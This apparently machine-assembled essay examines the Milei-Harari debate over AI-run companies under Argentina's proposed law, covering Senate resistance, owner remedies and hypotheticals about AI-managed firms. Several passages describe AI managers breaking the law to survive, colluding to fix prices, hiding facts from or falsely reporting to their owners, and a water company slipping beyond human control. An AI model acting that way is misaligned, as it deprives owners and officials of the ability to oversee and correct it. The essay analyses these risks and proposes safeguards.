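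Harari argued that companies run by AI would be very good at finding legal loopholes and hard to deter from breaking the law. A human chief executive fears bankruptcy for the company but fears ten years in prison even more. An AI chief executive would have no existence outside the company, so bankruptcy would be the end of it, and Harari expected it to do anything to avoid that.

Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company, an early limited-liability company that helped make Amsterdam rich. Harari answered that the company also burned Jayakarta in 1619 and built Batavia in its place, from which it ruled an empire for the benefit of its shareholders. He warned that Argentina might become a new Batavia, ruled by AI-run companies.

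Milei responded later that month, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. He said that nobody can imprison an ordinary company either, and that states punish companies by fining them, taking their assets or dissolving them. He argued that those penalties should also deter an AI agent that values its survival or its resources. He added that humans exploit loopholes too, and nobody abolishes corporations for that reason. Milei thought an AI that could calculate consequences precisely might even be more cautious than a human. He also argued that such organisations would appear even without legal recognition, and would then be harder to regulate.

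Milei and Harari both assume that an AI manager would care whether its company survived. They draw opposite conclusions, but each could be right about a different company. Suppose an illegal scheme would bring in $50,000, with a 10% chance that the state discovers it and confiscates everything the company has. A company worth $1 million would risk an expected loss of $100,000 to gain $50,000, so it has good reason to refuse. A company with $10,000 in cash and a $60,000 debt due tomorrow will fail if it stays honest, but has a 90% chance of surviving if it cheats. Milei's penalties would deter the rich company, while Harari's warning applies to the failing one. A rule that closed companies before they ran out of money, as the capital rules in Delaware's draft might, would reduce the number with this incentive to cheat.

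Current AI systems may fit neither account. When Grok 4.20 had almost run out of cash in YC-Bench, it accepted a hopeless contract, which looked more like incompetence than a desperate attempt to survive.

Harari also assumes that AI would enter the financial system by gaining legal personhood. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that under the bill, the legal person would be the company. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and Ana can already let a program act through Larch, so defeating the bill would not keep AI out of the financial system. Harari's worry is better directed at companies with no responsible human, whatever their legal form.

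Milei assumes that the state can find the company and its assets. In a defense of their own design on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the A-corp's proposers say Harari's objection has force because the bill provides for neither a registry nor owner disclosure. Milei also assumes that officials will be willing to act. A government is less likely to dissolve a company that paid for its election campaign, and his reply, as the Herald reports it, does not address this. A legislature could ban political donations by AI-run companies without settling any of the other questions.

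The Batavia example partly weakens Harari's argument, because humans ran the Dutch East India Company and their fear of prison did not protect Jayakarta. The company remained under the control of its directors in the Netherlands, while the people it ruled had no say. The example is better evidence of the danger of giving companies political power than of the danger of AI.

### Resistance in Argentina's Senate

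The dispute soon affected the bill. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that they wanted to require automated companies to have responsible humans. In September more than thirty civil-society organisations asked her to remove automated companies from the bill altogether, according to Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026). They objected that a company might have a legal representative in name only and no documented human supervision. They also wanted a human to authorise in advance any significant corporate act taken with AI.

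Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso* reported that senators from several parties had said privately that they would not vote for autonomous companies. Jedlička says the gradual accounts leave out this kind of opposition. In early October the bill was still in the Senate and its text could change. So far the opposition has slowed one new form of company, but not the use of AI managers in ordinary companies.

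Bullrich's change would give victims somebody to sue, but it would preserve human control only if that person could also replace the AI. The organisations' demand for authorisation in advance comes closer to ensuring human control, though it would fail if the person approved everything without reading it.

### What people could still do

Owners have the most direct remedy, because they can replace the board or, as Arbel and colleagues note of A-corps, take out the assets and wind the company up. If the owners do nothing, the bank, server host, electricity supplier and landlord that Larch depends on can each stop serving it, and a court can freeze its money. These powers are weaker against a business that holds cryptocurrency and rents servers under a false name, and courts are slow compared with software that can move money in seconds.

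Arbel and colleagues also reply to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that people would still have the vote. Voters could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, bar AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. They could also require developers to vary how they train models, so that AI systems did not all have the same goals. These measures would have to come early, while the companies were still too small to influence the vote.

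They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help stop any that go rogue. Andon Labs' simulations give this mixed support. GPT-5.6 Sol's undercutting helped customers, but all three competitors had been willing to fix prices, so companies that benefit from the law may still break it together.

Critics of the argument from competition can also point out that large corporations already act beyond any one person's control. This shows that an owner's ignorance alone does not amount to loss of control. But a human board can meet and dismiss a chief executive, and employees can refuse an order or report it to the police. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, adds that a corporation acts at the speed of the humans who direct it, while somebody can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a related doubt about Kulveit and colleagues'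 assumption that institutions are now reasonably well aligned with human interests. If corporations already serve most people badly, AI would worsen an existing problem.

The best reason to expect this to take time is that present systems are unreliable. Owners are unlikely to leave a profitable business alone with a manager as careless as Mona. Better models would remove this protection against losing control.

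### A profitable subsidiary with an AI-run owner

Suppose an AI manages Larch Roastery, which makes a profit of $400,000 a year. A second AI manages Larch Holdings, which owns the roastery. Both companies are Delaware LLCs, so neither needs a human manager. Ana is the only member of Larch Holdings.

She learns from a neighbour's photograph that the roastery saves $60,000 a year by releasing waste water into a river, which is legal there. She tells the AI at Larch Holdings to stop it. If the AI passes on the order and the roastery obeys, she has changed the company's aims. If the AI ignores her or falsely claims to have obeyed, she can sign a document that replaces it, then send copies to the bank and the firm that hosts the software. The new manager can then replace the roastery's AI. The extra company delays her by a few days, but she is still in control.

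Her weak point is that all the official reports came through two AI managers, and neither mentioned the river. She might also decide that she prefers the $60,000. The river would then stay dirty because of her choice, without anyone having lost control.

If Ana has left and the two companies own each other, no human owner can intervene. A legislature could still ban the discharge, and if the roastery disobeyed, a court could appoint someone to take over both companies. But officials would have to notice the arrangement first. Companies usually come to a court's attention because they have not paid somebody, and the roastery pays its suppliers and taxes on time, so it could operate for decades without anyone asking who runs it.

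An AI-run company that supplied a city's water would be much harder to deal with than the roastery. Suppose AI also runs the company's bank and the firm that hosts its software, and the last engineers who understood the pumps have retired. The mayor orders a change of management. Her order reaches only other AI-run companies, which might not carry it out, and even if they did, no human could operate the pumps. She could have the power cut, but then the city would have no water. By the test, humans would have lost control of the company, even though the mayor still had every legal right she needed.

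The mayor would be in that position only if all five premises came true, and the city could prevent it at several points. It could require the bank to have human staff who can freeze an account. It could also employ twenty engineers and have them run the pumps by hand for one week a year.
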